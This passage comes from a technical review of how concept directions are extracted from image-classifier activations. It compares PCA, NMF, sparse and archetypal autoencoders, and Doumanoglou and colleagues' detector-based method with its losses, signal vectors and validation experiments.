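All patches share the $I$ directions $s_i$ and the constant vector $c$, and the coefficient $\hat\alpha_{p,i}$ is the amount of direction $i$ in patch $p$. This is the linear model from the first section, but only $x_p$ is known. The $s_i$ serve as encoding directions, and the coefficients estimate the signal values.

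The error alone can't settle the directions, since rotating them and adjusting the coefficients to match leaves the sum unchanged. Each method therefore adds rules of its own:

| Method | Directions | Coefficients | Constant $c$ | Reading a new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | perpendicular | any sign | the mean | inner product with $s_i$ |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative entries | never negative | none | solve a small optimisation problem |
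| Sparse autoencoder | any angle | never negative, mostly zero | learned | separate filter $w_i$ and threshold |

Clustering with k-means also fits the formula, with one coefficient equal to 1 in each patch and the rest equal to 0.

### Principal components

PCA subtracts the mean $c$ and picks the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ with the largest eigenvalues. Because they are perpendicular and have length one, the coefficient for direction $s_i$ is $s_i^\top(x - c)$, so PCA uses $s_i$ both to read the coefficient from the activation and to write it into the reconstruction.

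Principal components always meet the previous section's condition for a filter to double as an encoding direction, because multiplying them by $\Sigma_x$ leaves their direction unchanged. But the condition only makes reading and writing agree, and both can still be wrong. In the four-patch example, the concept direction is $(1, 0)$, the distractor is $(1, 1)$, and the covariance matrix has rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, so the principal components are roughly $(1, 0.62)$ and $(1, -1.62)$. Together they reconstruct all four patches without error, but neither matches the concept direction or the distractor. The first component lies between the concept direction and the distractor, so moving along it adds some of both.

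*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to pooled activations, with one vector per image, mainly in the network Inception-v3. SVD gives the principal components if the mean is subtracted first. The paper's formula doesn't subtract it, so the leading vector can largely reflect the average activation.

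The most important singular vector for the class "police van" responded to the van's tyres and police markings, but also to dogs' chests. To separate such mixtures, Graziani and colleagues clustered the images with the highest coefficients on a singular vector and used each cluster's average activation as a new vector. This split the police van vector into one for the police logo and one for dog fur. Another singular vector split into babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Most singular vectors needed no splitting, unlike many single neurons.

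However, the new vectors are no longer perpendicular, so the inner product no longer gives the right coefficient. They are also plain averages, so unlike pattern-CAVs, they still contain the constant part that all images share.

### Non-negative factorisation

Many convolutional networks apply the ReLU function after each layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, made use of this. They factored the patch embeddings of the last convolutional layer under the rule that neither directions nor coefficients may be negative:

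$$\min_{\hat\alpha \ge 0,\; s \ge 0}\ \sum_p \Big\lVert x_p - \sum_i \hat\alpha_{p,i}\, s_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Under this rule, parts can add up but not cancel, so the directions tend to represent recognisable pieces such as an animal's eyes or ears.

NMF gives writing directions but no filters. To read a new patch, Zhang and colleagues keep the directions fixed and solve for the coefficients again. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) do the same in *CRAFT*, where they apply NMF to the pooled activations of random image crops. They explain that the pseudo-inverse, a matrix that solves the least-squares problem directly, doesn't work here because it can produce negative coefficients, which NMF forbids. As long as the same coefficients stay above zero, the correct solution is linear in $x$, so each direction does have a filter locally. But that filter changes whenever another direction's coefficient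 falls to zero or rises above it.

The four patches show how much a reading can depend on the other directions. All three pairs below rebuild every patch exactly with non-negative coefficients:

| Concept direction | Other direction | Amount of concept read from the patch $(5, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 3 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 5 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(3, 2)$ | 2 |

The true amount is 3. All three rows have the correct writing direction for the concept and zero reconstruction error, but the reading is correct only when the distractor's direction is also correct.

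The middle row is the two channels. The same solution exists in any layer with non-negative activations when $I = D$, in which each direction is one channel, each coefficient is that channel's activation, and the error is zero. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore treat NMF with $I = D$ as identical to using single channels. Other zero-error solutions may exist, as they do here, but the objective doesn't favour them.

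Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a few directions to one class at a time, as does CRAFT. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead ran NMF on a whole layer, with hundreds of directions for all classes together, and acknowledge that this may put NMF at a disadvantage.

NMF has a different problem because it lacks a constant $c$. Suppose every patch starts from $(10, 10)$ and a concept raises the first channel while lowering the second, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. The activations stay positive, but NMF can't represent that direction, and it must also use some of its directions to represent the constant part. Doumanoglou and colleagues built synthetic data in which the encoding directions had negative entries and weren't perpendicular. They argued, without running the methods, that neither NMF nor PCA could recover those directions.

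NMF also can't run on networks such as EfficientNet, whose activation function (SiLU) can output negative values. Semi-NMF, a variant that requires only the coefficients to be non-negative, works on these networks.

### Accurate reconstructions that people can't interpret

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, PCA and k-means clustering in two ways. To measure fidelity, they replaced the last layer's activations with their reconstructions and checked how much the network's predictions changed. They did this for two ResNet50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on bird photographs, with 5 to 50 directions per class. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and clustering did worst. PCA's good result is unsurprising, because no other set of the same number of directions gives a smaller squared error.

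They also tested whether people could understand the concepts. Each of 157 participants saw images with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates, all from the same class and each illustrated by example images. Random guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
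| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-v3. Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20 percent, which raises the averages somewhat. PCA reconstructed the activations most faithfully but gave the least recognisable concepts, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that the individual directions mean anything to a person.

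### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active coefficients. Its basic form is

$$\hat\alpha_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i^\top (x - c) + e_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{I} \hat\alpha_i\, s_i$$

where $e_i$ is a learned offset that sets how strong a reading has to be before the coefficient rises above zero. Training minimises

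$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \hat\alpha_i$$

The second term, scaled by $\lambda$, penalises large coefficients and pushes many of them to zero. Other versions control the number of active coefficients more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU autoencoder sets any coefficient below a threshold to zero.

The autoencoder's encoder holds the filters $w_i$, which are *decoding* directions because they read concepts out of the network's activations, and its decoder holds the *encoding* directions $s_i$. The names are reversed because the autoencoder encodes activations as coefficients, whereas the network encodes concepts as activations.

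This design removes several of the restrictions above. Reading and writing directions can differ, their entries can be negative, the angles between directions are unconstrained, and there is a constant term. There can also be many more directions than channels, which matters if the network stores concepts in superposition. But the filters and encoding directions are linked only through the reconstruction error and the sparsity rule, so no term requires a filter to ignore the encoding directions of other concepts.

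*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested these autoencoders on five image models, including the convolutional networks ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. Its most detailed comparison used 2,000 directions in DINOv2, a vision transformer. A TopK autoencoder explained 89.5 percent of the variance in the activations, against 67.4 percent for semi-NMF. However, retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed gave rather different directions. When the directions from two runs were matched as closely as possible, their average cosine similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.93 for semi-NMF.

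Fel and colleagues interpret a value around 0.5 as meaning that roughly half the concepts survive a rerun and the other half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had a partner at a cosine similarity of 0.5, in which case no concept would survive intact.

Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires each encoding direction to be a weighted average of real activations or, in practice, of 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. On DINOv2, it reached a stability of 0.93 while accounting for 89.3 percent of the variance.

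In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found a serious flaw in this result. All archetypal runs began with the same cluster centres as their directions, so they agreed perfectly before training started. Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting points and trained them on activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model. They measured the average distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from each direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run. After 50 million tokens, this distance was about 0.17 for ordinary TopK autoencoders and 0.35 for archetypal ones, so the constraint slowed agreement between runs.

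They also point out that directions can look alike because they share a large constant part. The DINOv2 cluster centres had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.30, which fell to about zero once the mean was subtracted. The language-model runs give little idea of how stable archetypal autoencoders would be on an image model. But because of the shared starting point, the figure of 0.93 should not count as evidence that separate runs discover the same concepts.

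### Results on convolutional networks

Fel and colleagues' other two benchmarks don't depend on agreement between runs. One compares the directions with the classifier's weights. For each class, it takes the largest inner product between the class's weight vector $u_k$ and any encoding direction, then averages over classes. A score of 1 means every class vector has an exact match.

| Network | Number of directions | TopK | Archetypal | Relaxed archetypal |
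|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 512 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ResNet50 | 32,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The last column is for the loosest setting tested. In a layer with 2,048 channels, 32,000 random directions would score about 0.09, so the ordinary autoencoder's 0.17 on ConvNeXt is low.

The benchmark measures something relevant, because $u_k^\top s_i$ determines how much a step along $s_i$ changes the class logit. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean the concepts are good. A wheel is evidence for many classes, so its direction shouldn't match any one class vector closely, whereas a set of templates for whole classes would score very well. This may favor archetypal directions, since averages of activations from similar images can resemble such templates.

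The other benchmark used collages of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. Each method got as many directions as there were objects, and was tested on whether a threshold on a single coefficient could detect a given object. On ResNet50, the archetypal autoencoder was right 96.3 percent of the time, the ordinary TopK autoencoder 81.5 percent, PCA 82.9 percent and semi-NMF 83.3 percent. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the size of the set. The ordinary autoencoder's extra flexibility gave it no advantage over PCA on this task.

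Neither benchmark tests how changing a coefficient affects the prediction. Fel and colleagues cite earlier work that lists the limited effects of such interventions as one of the known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Doumanoglou and colleagues did not compare their method with sparse autoencoders because they restricted their experiments to $I \le D$.

### Whether the network uses the directions

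Reconstruction uses only the statistics of activations, so Chormai and colleagues' warning that the directions may hardly affect the network's output applies here. Suppose a layer contains two unrelated concepts with perpendicular directions. The first has a standard deviation of 10, and its direction is perpendicular to every class vector. The second has a standard deviation of only 1 but determines the class. A reconstruction method limited to one direction will keep the first, which accounts for 99 percent of the variance, and lose all the information that determines the class.

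Graziani and colleagues address this problem by ranking the singular vectors by their effect on the output instead of by their variance. For each image, they multiply the slope of the output along a vector by the amount of that vector in the image. They then compare the average of this product for one class with the values for all other classes, in units of standard deviation.

To check the ranking, they removed the five most important concepts for each class, and accuracy on validation images fell from 76.2 to 67.6 percent. Setting random weights to zero lowered it only to 73.4 percent. They removed a concept by zeroing the weights of the channels with the largest entries in its vector, 204 out of 2,048 for the first "lionfish" concept. The drop shows that those channels matter, but it's weaker evidence about the direction itself because a channel can also carry other concepts.

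Zhang and colleagues' answer is to measure what the reconstruction leaves out. When only pooling and a linear head follow, the logit splits exactly into

$$\ell_k = \sum_i \bar\alpha_i\, u_k^\top s_i + u_k^\top \bar{r} + t_k$$

where $\bar\alpha_i$ is the average coefficient over the image and $\bar r$ is the average of what the directions fail to rebuild. If the term with $\bar r$ is small, the directions together contain nearly everything the classifier uses for that class. With 30 or more directions per class, using the reconstructions in place of the original activations cost PCA and NMF 2 to 5 percent in accuracy. This is a good answer to the worry that the important information has been lost, though it doesn't show that the information is divided up correctly among the directions.

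CRAFT estimates importance by varying the coefficients. It multiplies each one by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, passes the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network, and records the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{var}(Y \mid \text{all } M_j \text{ with } j \ne i)\big]}{\operatorname{var}(Y)}$$

which is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed. Unlike a gradient, it covers large changes and interactions between concepts. In a last layer followed by pooling and a linear head, it reduces to the concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of all squared contributions. A concept that adds 3 to the logit then gets the same importance as one that subtracts 3, so the index has to be read together with the sign of $u_k^\top s_i$.

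In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol index lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV score. In one experiment, participants studied a classifier's predictions, with or without CRAFT's explanations, and then guessed its output for new images. Those given the explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as those without for huskies and wolves, and 1.15 times as accurate for fossil leaves. The explanations didn't help with two species of fox, where the ratio was 0.87.

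In one of CRAFT's examples, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which are common in pictures of people shovelling. Such an example could help identify what to correct, if the directions are right.

Ranking can't guarantee that, because it starts from directions already fixed by the factorisation. In the four-patch example with the class vector $(1, -1)$, the second direction has no effect on the class if the directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, but counts against it if they are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both pairs reconstruct every patch perfectly and give the same logits, so we can't choose between them using reconstruction error or the fidelity of the predictions.

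## Finding direction pairs by clustering activations

Another way to choose directions is by the patches they pick out. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) starts from the observation that, among hundreds of accurate detectors learned from labelled examples, almost all stay off for any one patch. For example, a patch of a red car sets off the detectors for "car" and "red" but not those for "plane", "sky" or "white". The method, UIBE, searches without labels for filters and thresholds that leave almost all detectors off for each patch, on the assumption that such detectors will match concepts.

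For $I$ detectors, the outputs for one patch embedding are

$$y_p = \sigma(W^\top x_p - b)$$

where the columns of $W$ are the filters $w_i$, $b$ holds the thresholds and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The patches for which $y_{p,i}$ is above one half form cluster $i$, and they all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A patch can belong to several clusters or to none.

A sparse autoencoder also favours solutions with few active coefficients, but its penalty grows with the size of each coefficient. Here the sigmoid levels off at 1, so a patch full of sky is penalised hardly more than one that is clearly above the "sky" threshold. The method also has no objective for reconstructing $x_p$.

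### The losses and the shortcuts they block

The sparsity loss expresses the main idea. It divides the outputs for a patch by their sum, which gives shares $q_{p,i} = y_{p,i} / \sum_j y_{p,j}$, and takes the entropy of the shares, averaged over patches:

$$\mathcal{L}^{s} = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[-\sum_i q_{p,i} \log_2 q_{p,i}\Big]$$

If $k$ detectors are equally active and the rest are off, the entropy is $\log_2 k$, which is 0 for one detector, 1 for two and 2 for four.

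On its own, this loss has useless solutions. Take a patch with the outputs $(0.96, 0.02, 0.02)$, whose entropy is 0.28. Dividing all three outputs by ten leaves the shares and the entropy unchanged, but now no detector is anywhere near one half and the patch belongs to no cluster. The maximum-activation loss rules this out:

$$\mathcal{L}^{ma} = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[-\sum_i q_{p,i} \log_2 y_{p,i}\Big]$$

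For each patch, the maximum-activation loss equals the entropy minus $\log_2 \sum_i y_{p,i}$. In the example, it rises from 0.28 to 3.60 when the outputs shrink. It can't replace the sparsity loss, because when $k$ detectors are fully on and the rest are off, the two terms cancel and the maximum-activation loss is zero for every $k$.

Both losses are also zero if a single detector fires for every patch and the others never fire. The inactive-detector loss therefore requires each detector to select at least a share $\nu$ of all patches:

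$$\mathcal{L}^{ic} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\tfrac{1}{\nu}\max\big(0,\ \nu - \mathbb{E}_p[y_{p,i}^{\gamma}]\big)\Big]$$

The exponent $\gamma > 1$ shrinks intermediate outputs, so a detector can't meet its quota with values around 0.5. This simplified form comes from Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (2024), which also added a first loss based on the network's predictions. The original version set different quotas for different groups of detectors, but varying the quotas made little difference.

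When Doumanoglou and colleagues left out the inactive-detector loss, the detectors for ResNet18 and VGG16 matched labelled concepts much less well in total than the networks' single channels did. When they included it, the detectors matched the concepts better than the channels did in both networks.

There is one more shortcut. Multiplying a filter and its threshold by 100 doesn't move the boundary, but it pushes almost every output to 0 or 1. Any boundary then looks confident, even one that cuts through a dense group of similar patches. The margin loss penalises the average length of the filters:

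$$\mathcal{L}^{mm} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i \frac{1}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{1}{\lVert w_i \rVert}$$

With short filters, the outputs can only be confident if few patches lie close to the boundary.

These losses prevent the obvious shortcuts, but the sparsity loss also penalizes correct labels when a patch has more than one. A patch of a red car that activates both "car" and "red" receives a penalty of one bit. The loss would be lower with one detector for red cars and another for white cars. Sparsity is therefore better suited to finding concepts that exclude one another than concepts that overlap. The loss also allows several detectors for one concept, as long as they select different patches, and UIBE found such groups.

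### Perpendicular filters

UIBE also forces the filters to be perpendicular. Doumanoglou and colleagues reasoned that "car" and "red" are independent, so knowing that a patch is a car should not help us predict whether it is red. They argued that if the angle between the two filters were less than 90 degrees, some patches would count as red merely because they count as cars.

The directions in a large set can't all be much more than 90 degrees apart, although a wider angle would make sense for concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "tree". The squared length of a sum of $I$ unit vectors can't be negative, so the average cosine similarity between pairs is at least $-1/(I-1)$. With $I = 512$, the number of filters, the smallest angle in the set can't exceed about 90.1 degrees. Doumanoglou and colleagues found the same limit numerically by spreading directions as far apart as possible.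 They acknowledged that the argument doesn't cover positively correlated concepts, such as "car" and "car wheel".

The argument about independent concepts doesn't hold under the signal–distractor model either. If two independent concepts have the encoding directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the filters that read them exactly are $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are 135 degrees apart. Making the filters perpendicular would make at least one of the readings inexact. Each filter needs to be perpendicular to the *encoding* direction of the other concept, not to the other filter.

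As a check, Doumanoglou and colleagues measured the angles between filters they had trained with labels for 660 objects and parts. In ResNet18 the angles averaged 85.7 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3.8, which they took as support for perpendicular filters. But random directions in 512 dimensions have angles of about 90 degrees with a standard deviation of 2.5, so most pairs would be nearly perpendicular anyway. The closest pair of filters was only 45.5 degrees apart, which a set of perpendicular filters would not allow.

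### Free filters and a target for each loss

The method for finding direction pairs keeps the detectors but lets the filters take any angle. Doumanoglou and colleagues added two losses to keep the filters interpretable.

The inactive-detector loss sets only a minimum, so one detector could still take nearly everything once the others have filled their quotas. The over-active-detector loss sets a maximum share $\rho$. For detector $i$ it is

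$$\mathcal{L}^{eac}_i = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_p[y_{p,i}^{\gamma}] - \rho\big)$$

A weighted average then combines the detectors, giving the most weight to those that violate the limits most, as a smooth substitute for taking the maximum. For ResNet18, the limits corresponded to clusters of 400 to 50,000 patches. A concept that fills more than 50,000 patches, as "sky" might, has to be split between detectors.

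The focal sparsity loss replaces the plain average in the sparsity loss. In a plain average, a large number of patches with one clear cluster can hide a smaller number that belong to many. The new version weights the entropy $\mathcal{L}^s_p$ of each patch:

$$\mathcal{L}^{fs} = \frac{\sum_p \theta_p\, \mathcal{L}^s_p}{\sum_p \theta_p}, \qquad \theta_p \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k_p^{\mu}}$$

Here $k_p$ is the number of clusters the patch belongs to and $\mu$ is a positive exponent. With $\mu = 1$, a patch in one cluster gets a weight of 0 and a patch in four clusters gets a weight of 0.75.

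Several of these losses conflict. Long filters make outputs more confident, for instance, but the margin loss favors short ones. UIBE summed its losses with fixed weights, and the best weights depend on the network. In a search by Doumanoglou and colleagues, the best weight for the maximum-activation loss was 2.8 for ResNet18 and 6.7 for VGG16. The search relied on labels to score the results, which users of an unsupervised method don't have.

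The later method sets a target for most losses instead of a weight. For ResNet18, the problem is

$$\min\ 2.6\,\mathcal{L}^{fs} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}^{ur} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}^{ma} \le 0.8,\ \ \mathcal{L}^{mm} \le 5,\ \ \mathcal{L}^{ic} \le 0,\ \ \mathcal{L}^{eac} \le 0$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{ur}$ is a loss that uses the network's own predictions. One version of the method adds a further limit, on the filter–signal orthogonality loss described below.

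An augmented Lagrangian turns the limits into something that gradient descent can handle. In its standard form, it adds a term for each limit $\mathcal{L} \le \tau$:

$$\frac{1}{2r}\Big[\max\big(0,\ m + r(\mathcal{L} - \tau)\big)^2 - m^2\Big]$$

The constant $r$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the multiplier $m$ starts at zero. After each round of training, $m$ becomes $\max(0, m + r(\mathcal{L} - \tau))$. Training therefore puts increasing weight on a loss while it is above its target $\tau$ and decreasing weight once it is below.

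Targets are easier to understand than weights, but they still need tuning. A patch with a single active detector has a maximum-activation loss of 0.8 when that detector's output is 0.57, so the target requires outputs just above one half on a typical patch. For EfficientNet, lowering the limit on the margin loss from 5 to 4 raised one version's diversity score from 16.5 to 23.0. This score adds up the best match for each different labelled concept. The same change in the limit made almost no difference for ResNet18.

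### What freeing the filters changed

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested these changes separately, leaving out the loss that uses the network's predictions. These are the results for ResNet18 with 448 directions:

| Filters | New losses | Precision | Recall | Clusters per patch | Total match | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| perpendicular | none | 0.71 | 0.30 | 2.25 | 54.3 | 26.4 |
| free | none | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 40.9 | 19.1 |
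| free | focal sparsity | 0.85 | 0.19 | 1.13 | 39.3 | 25.4 |
| free | both | 0.83 | 0.22 | 1.29 | 47.1 | 29.0 |

Precision is the fraction of the selected patches that have the detector's concept, and recall is the fraction of the concept's patches that the detector selects. The total match is the sum of all detectors' overlap with labelled regions, including detectors that share a concept.

Removing the requirement that filters be perpendicular made the detectors more precise, but they matched fewer different concepts. Adding the two new losses raised this diversity above its original level and slightly lowered precision. Perpendicular filters still had the best recall and the best total match. Results were similar on EfficientNet, where precision rose from 0.67 to 0.74 and diversity from 14.4 to 16.0, while the total match fell from 46.9 to 28.7.

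So the free filters are better for someone who wants clean detectors for many different concepts, but they cover each concept less fully. No run trained perpendicular filters with the two new losses. The gain in diversity appeared only when those losses were added, so perpendicular filters might have benefited too.

The free filters start as perpendicular ones. Training finds these first, then removes the constraint and continues with the new losses. It then computes the encoding directions from the filters and finally adjusts everything together.

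### Signal vectors

The covariance estimator, which turns a filter into an encoding direction, assumed one concept and one distractor. Doumanoglou and colleagues extended the model to many concepts:

$$x_p = c + \sum_i \alpha_{p,i}\, s_i + \sum_f \beta_{p,f}\, d_f$$

If the distractors are independent of the concepts, applying the old estimator to concept $i$ gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, \alpha_i]}{\operatorname{var}[\alpha_i]} = s_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\operatorname{cov}[\alpha_i, \alpha_j]}{\operatorname{var}[\alpha_i]}\, s_j$$

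Correlated concepts contaminate the estimate as before, and mutually exclusive concepts always do because they are negatively correlated. For example, a patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the estimated direction for "car" contains a negative amount of "tree". Moving a patch along that direction would add car and remove tree.

The remedy is to compute the estimate only from patches in which the detector finds the concept. Among patches that all show cars, the switch between "car" and "tree" no longer occurs, so it can't produce a correlation. With $z_i = w_i^\top x$ as the reading, the signal vector is

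$$\hat s_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, z_i \mid z_i > b_i]}{\operatorname{var}[z_i \mid z_i > b_i]}$$

The signal vector is computed only from patches that contain the concept, so it measures how the activations change from a little sky to a lot of sky. A pattern-CAV also uses patches without the concept and measures the change from no sky to sky. The two vectors point the same way only if the network represents both changes along the same direction, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes.

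### Is independence within a cluster plausible?

Doumanoglou and colleagues *assume* that the amounts of different concepts are independent among patches that contain concept $i$. This may be roughly right for "car" and "tree", since most car patches contain little tree and the remaining variation could be unsystematic, but it looks doubtful for many other pairs.

For example, a patch that shows more of a car probably shows more of its wheels too, and this is just as true among car patches as among all patches. If the amount of wheel rises by half a unit for each unit of car, the signal vector is $s_{\text{car}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{wheel}}$, even when only car patches are used. The correlation between neckties and beards that distorted pattern-CAVs would have the same effect.

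Negative correlations can also remain. An image patch showing a boat usually contains some water, and a bigger boat leaves less room for it, so the signal vector for "boat" may have a negative "water" component.

The selection can even create a correlation if the filter for concept $i$ also picks up some of concept $j$. Among patches with a reading above the threshold, those with little of concept $i$ tend to have a lot of concept $j$, since otherwise they wouldn't have been selected. The two amounts are then negatively correlated within the cluster even if they are independent overall. This doesn't happen if the filter measures concept $i$ exactly, because restricting one of two independent quantities leaves them independent.

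Subsampling removes the large and common bias from concepts that switch each other off, but not the bias from concepts that vary together. How well it works also depends on how little the filter responds to other concepts.

### The filter–signal orthogonality loss

Under the model with many concepts, a filter's reading is

$$w_i^\top x_p = \alpha_{p,i}\, w_i^\top s_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_{p,j}\, w_i^\top s_j + \sum_f \beta_{p,f}\, w_i^\top d_f + w_i^\top c$$

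The last term is the same for every patch and drops out of any comparison between patches. To remove the second term, each filter has to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of all other concepts. The filter–signal orthogonality loss pushes the filters towards this, with signal vectors in place of the unknown encoding directions:

$$\mathcal{L}^{fso} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\Big[\big((1-\delta_{ij})\, \bar w_i^\top \bar s_j\big)^2\Big]}$$

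The bars mean both vectors have length one, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so a filter's direction can be arbitrarily close to that of its own signal vector.

This condition is much less restrictive than UIBE's constraint or Erogullari and colleagues' penalty on CAVs that aren't perpendicular to one another. Two filters can be at any angle to each other, and so can two signal vectors. In the two-dimensional example above, the filters $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$ satisfy the condition exactly for the encoding directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$.

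However, the condition limits the choice of filters. With 448 directions in 512 dimensions, each filter has to be perpendicular to 447 signal vectors. If those vectors are linearly independent, this leaves 65 dimensions in which the filter can be adjusted to avoid distractors. With 512 directions, it leaves only a single line. Doumanoglou and colleagues don't estimate the distractors, and they rely on the loss that uses the network's predictions to steer the filters away from them.

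A low value of this loss doesn't prove that the directions are right, because the signal vectors are computed from the filters and both can be wrong together. For example, principal components are perpendicular to one another and serve as both filters and encoding directions, so their orthogonality loss is zero even in the four-patch example, where they matched neither the concept nor the distractor. The loss makes filters and signal vectors consistent with each other, but finding the right set depends on the clustering losses.

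In trained networks, the loss fell to about 0.02 when Doumanoglou and colleagues included it in training, and was often close to 0.1 when they only measured it afterwards. They regard 0.1 as fairly close to perpendicular, which is true for a single pair of directions, but small overlaps add up. If 447 other concepts varied independently and by equal amounts, an overlap of 0.1 with each would produce errors with a standard deviation 2.1 times that of a single concept's amount. At 0.02, the factor would be 0.4. These figures are only a rough guide because real concepts don't vary equally, but an overlap of 0.1 isn't obviously negligible.

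### An experiment with known directions

To find out whether the method can recover the right directions, Doumanoglou and colleagues built synthetic data for which they knew the answer. There are three concepts, and each "image" has two patches with one concept each. The pair of concepts determines the class:

| Class | Concept in patch 1 | Concept in patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 2 |
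| c | 1 | 2 |

Each patch embedding has $D = 8$ coordinates and follows the model above, with three encoding directions and two distractors. A constant of 10 in every coordinate keeps the activations positive. The amount of a concept is uniform between 2.75 and 5 in patches that have it and between 0 and 2.25 in the others. The distractor amounts are uniform between 0 and 5 and independent of the concepts.

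Cosine similarities range from 0.21 to 0.42 between encoding directions, and from 0.22 to 0.45 between encoding directions and distractors. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network of one pooling layer and one linear layer using 1,000 images per class, and it classified 96.3 percent of test images correctly.

They first tested the estimator alone, using the true amounts of each concept instead of a filter's readings. When they included all patches, the estimates were noticeably off because the covariance between two concepts' amounts is $-0.4$ times the variance of either. For concept 0, the estimator therefore tends towards $s_0 - 0.4\,s_1 - 0.4\,s_2$, which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.79 with $s_0$, and collecting more data wouldn't help. When they included only the patches that have the concept, the estimates aligned perfectly with the true directions.

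Then they ran the whole method, without giving it the true amounts or any labels:

- Each of the three detectors selected exactly the patches of one concept.
- The signal vectors aligned almost perfectly with the true encoding directions.
- The filters were perpendicular to both distractors, although no loss required this directly.
- After subtracting the averages, the filters' readings differed from the true amounts by 0.06 (root mean squared error). The amounts themselves have a standard deviation of about 1.45.

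Without the filter–signal orthogonality loss, the detectors still found the three concepts, but the error in the readings rose to 0.31 and the signal vectors became less accurate. So a detector can classify every patch correctly and still measure the amount of the concept inaccurately.

The clustering losses may even encourage this mistake. For example, a filter might output $\alpha_0 - 0.1(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)$ instead of $\alpha_0$. Patches without concept 0 always contain one of the other concepts, so the subtraction lowers their outputs more and widens the average gap between patches with and without concept 0 from 2.75 to about 3.03. This filter separates the clusters better than the exact one, but it gives wrong amounts of concept 0, and the signal vector computed from it contains negative amounts of concepts 1 and 2. The orthogonality loss penalises this kind of filter.

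The experiment is good evidence that the parts of the method work together as intended, but it's an easy test. The method searched for three directions, which was the correct number. Every patch had exactly one concept, as the sparsity loss encourages. Most importantly, Doumanoglou and colleagues generated the amounts of the other concepts independently within each cluster, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with correlated concepts such as cars and wheels.

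### Checking the pairs in trained networks

Doumanoglou and colleagues could not measure the true directions in trained networks, so they compared the signal vectors with a direction they could measure. They took an image in which a detector finds its concept and repeatedly changed the pixels to increase the filter's reading at the positions with the concept. A picture with a skyscraper, for example, gradually filled with more skyscraper-like patterns. Every few steps they recorded the patch embeddings at those positions, then fitted a straight line through them. They call the line's direction the dreaming direction, after the Deep Dream technique for altering the pixels.

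If a filter and a signal vector belong together, the activations should move roughly along the signal vector as the filter's reading rises. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen pairs in ResNet18 and in EfficientNet, with ten images for each. About 90 percent of the cosine similarities between the activations' movement and the signal vector were above 0.7, both with and without the orthogonality loss. The agreement was clearly worse when they computed the signal vectors from all patches instead of only those with the concept.

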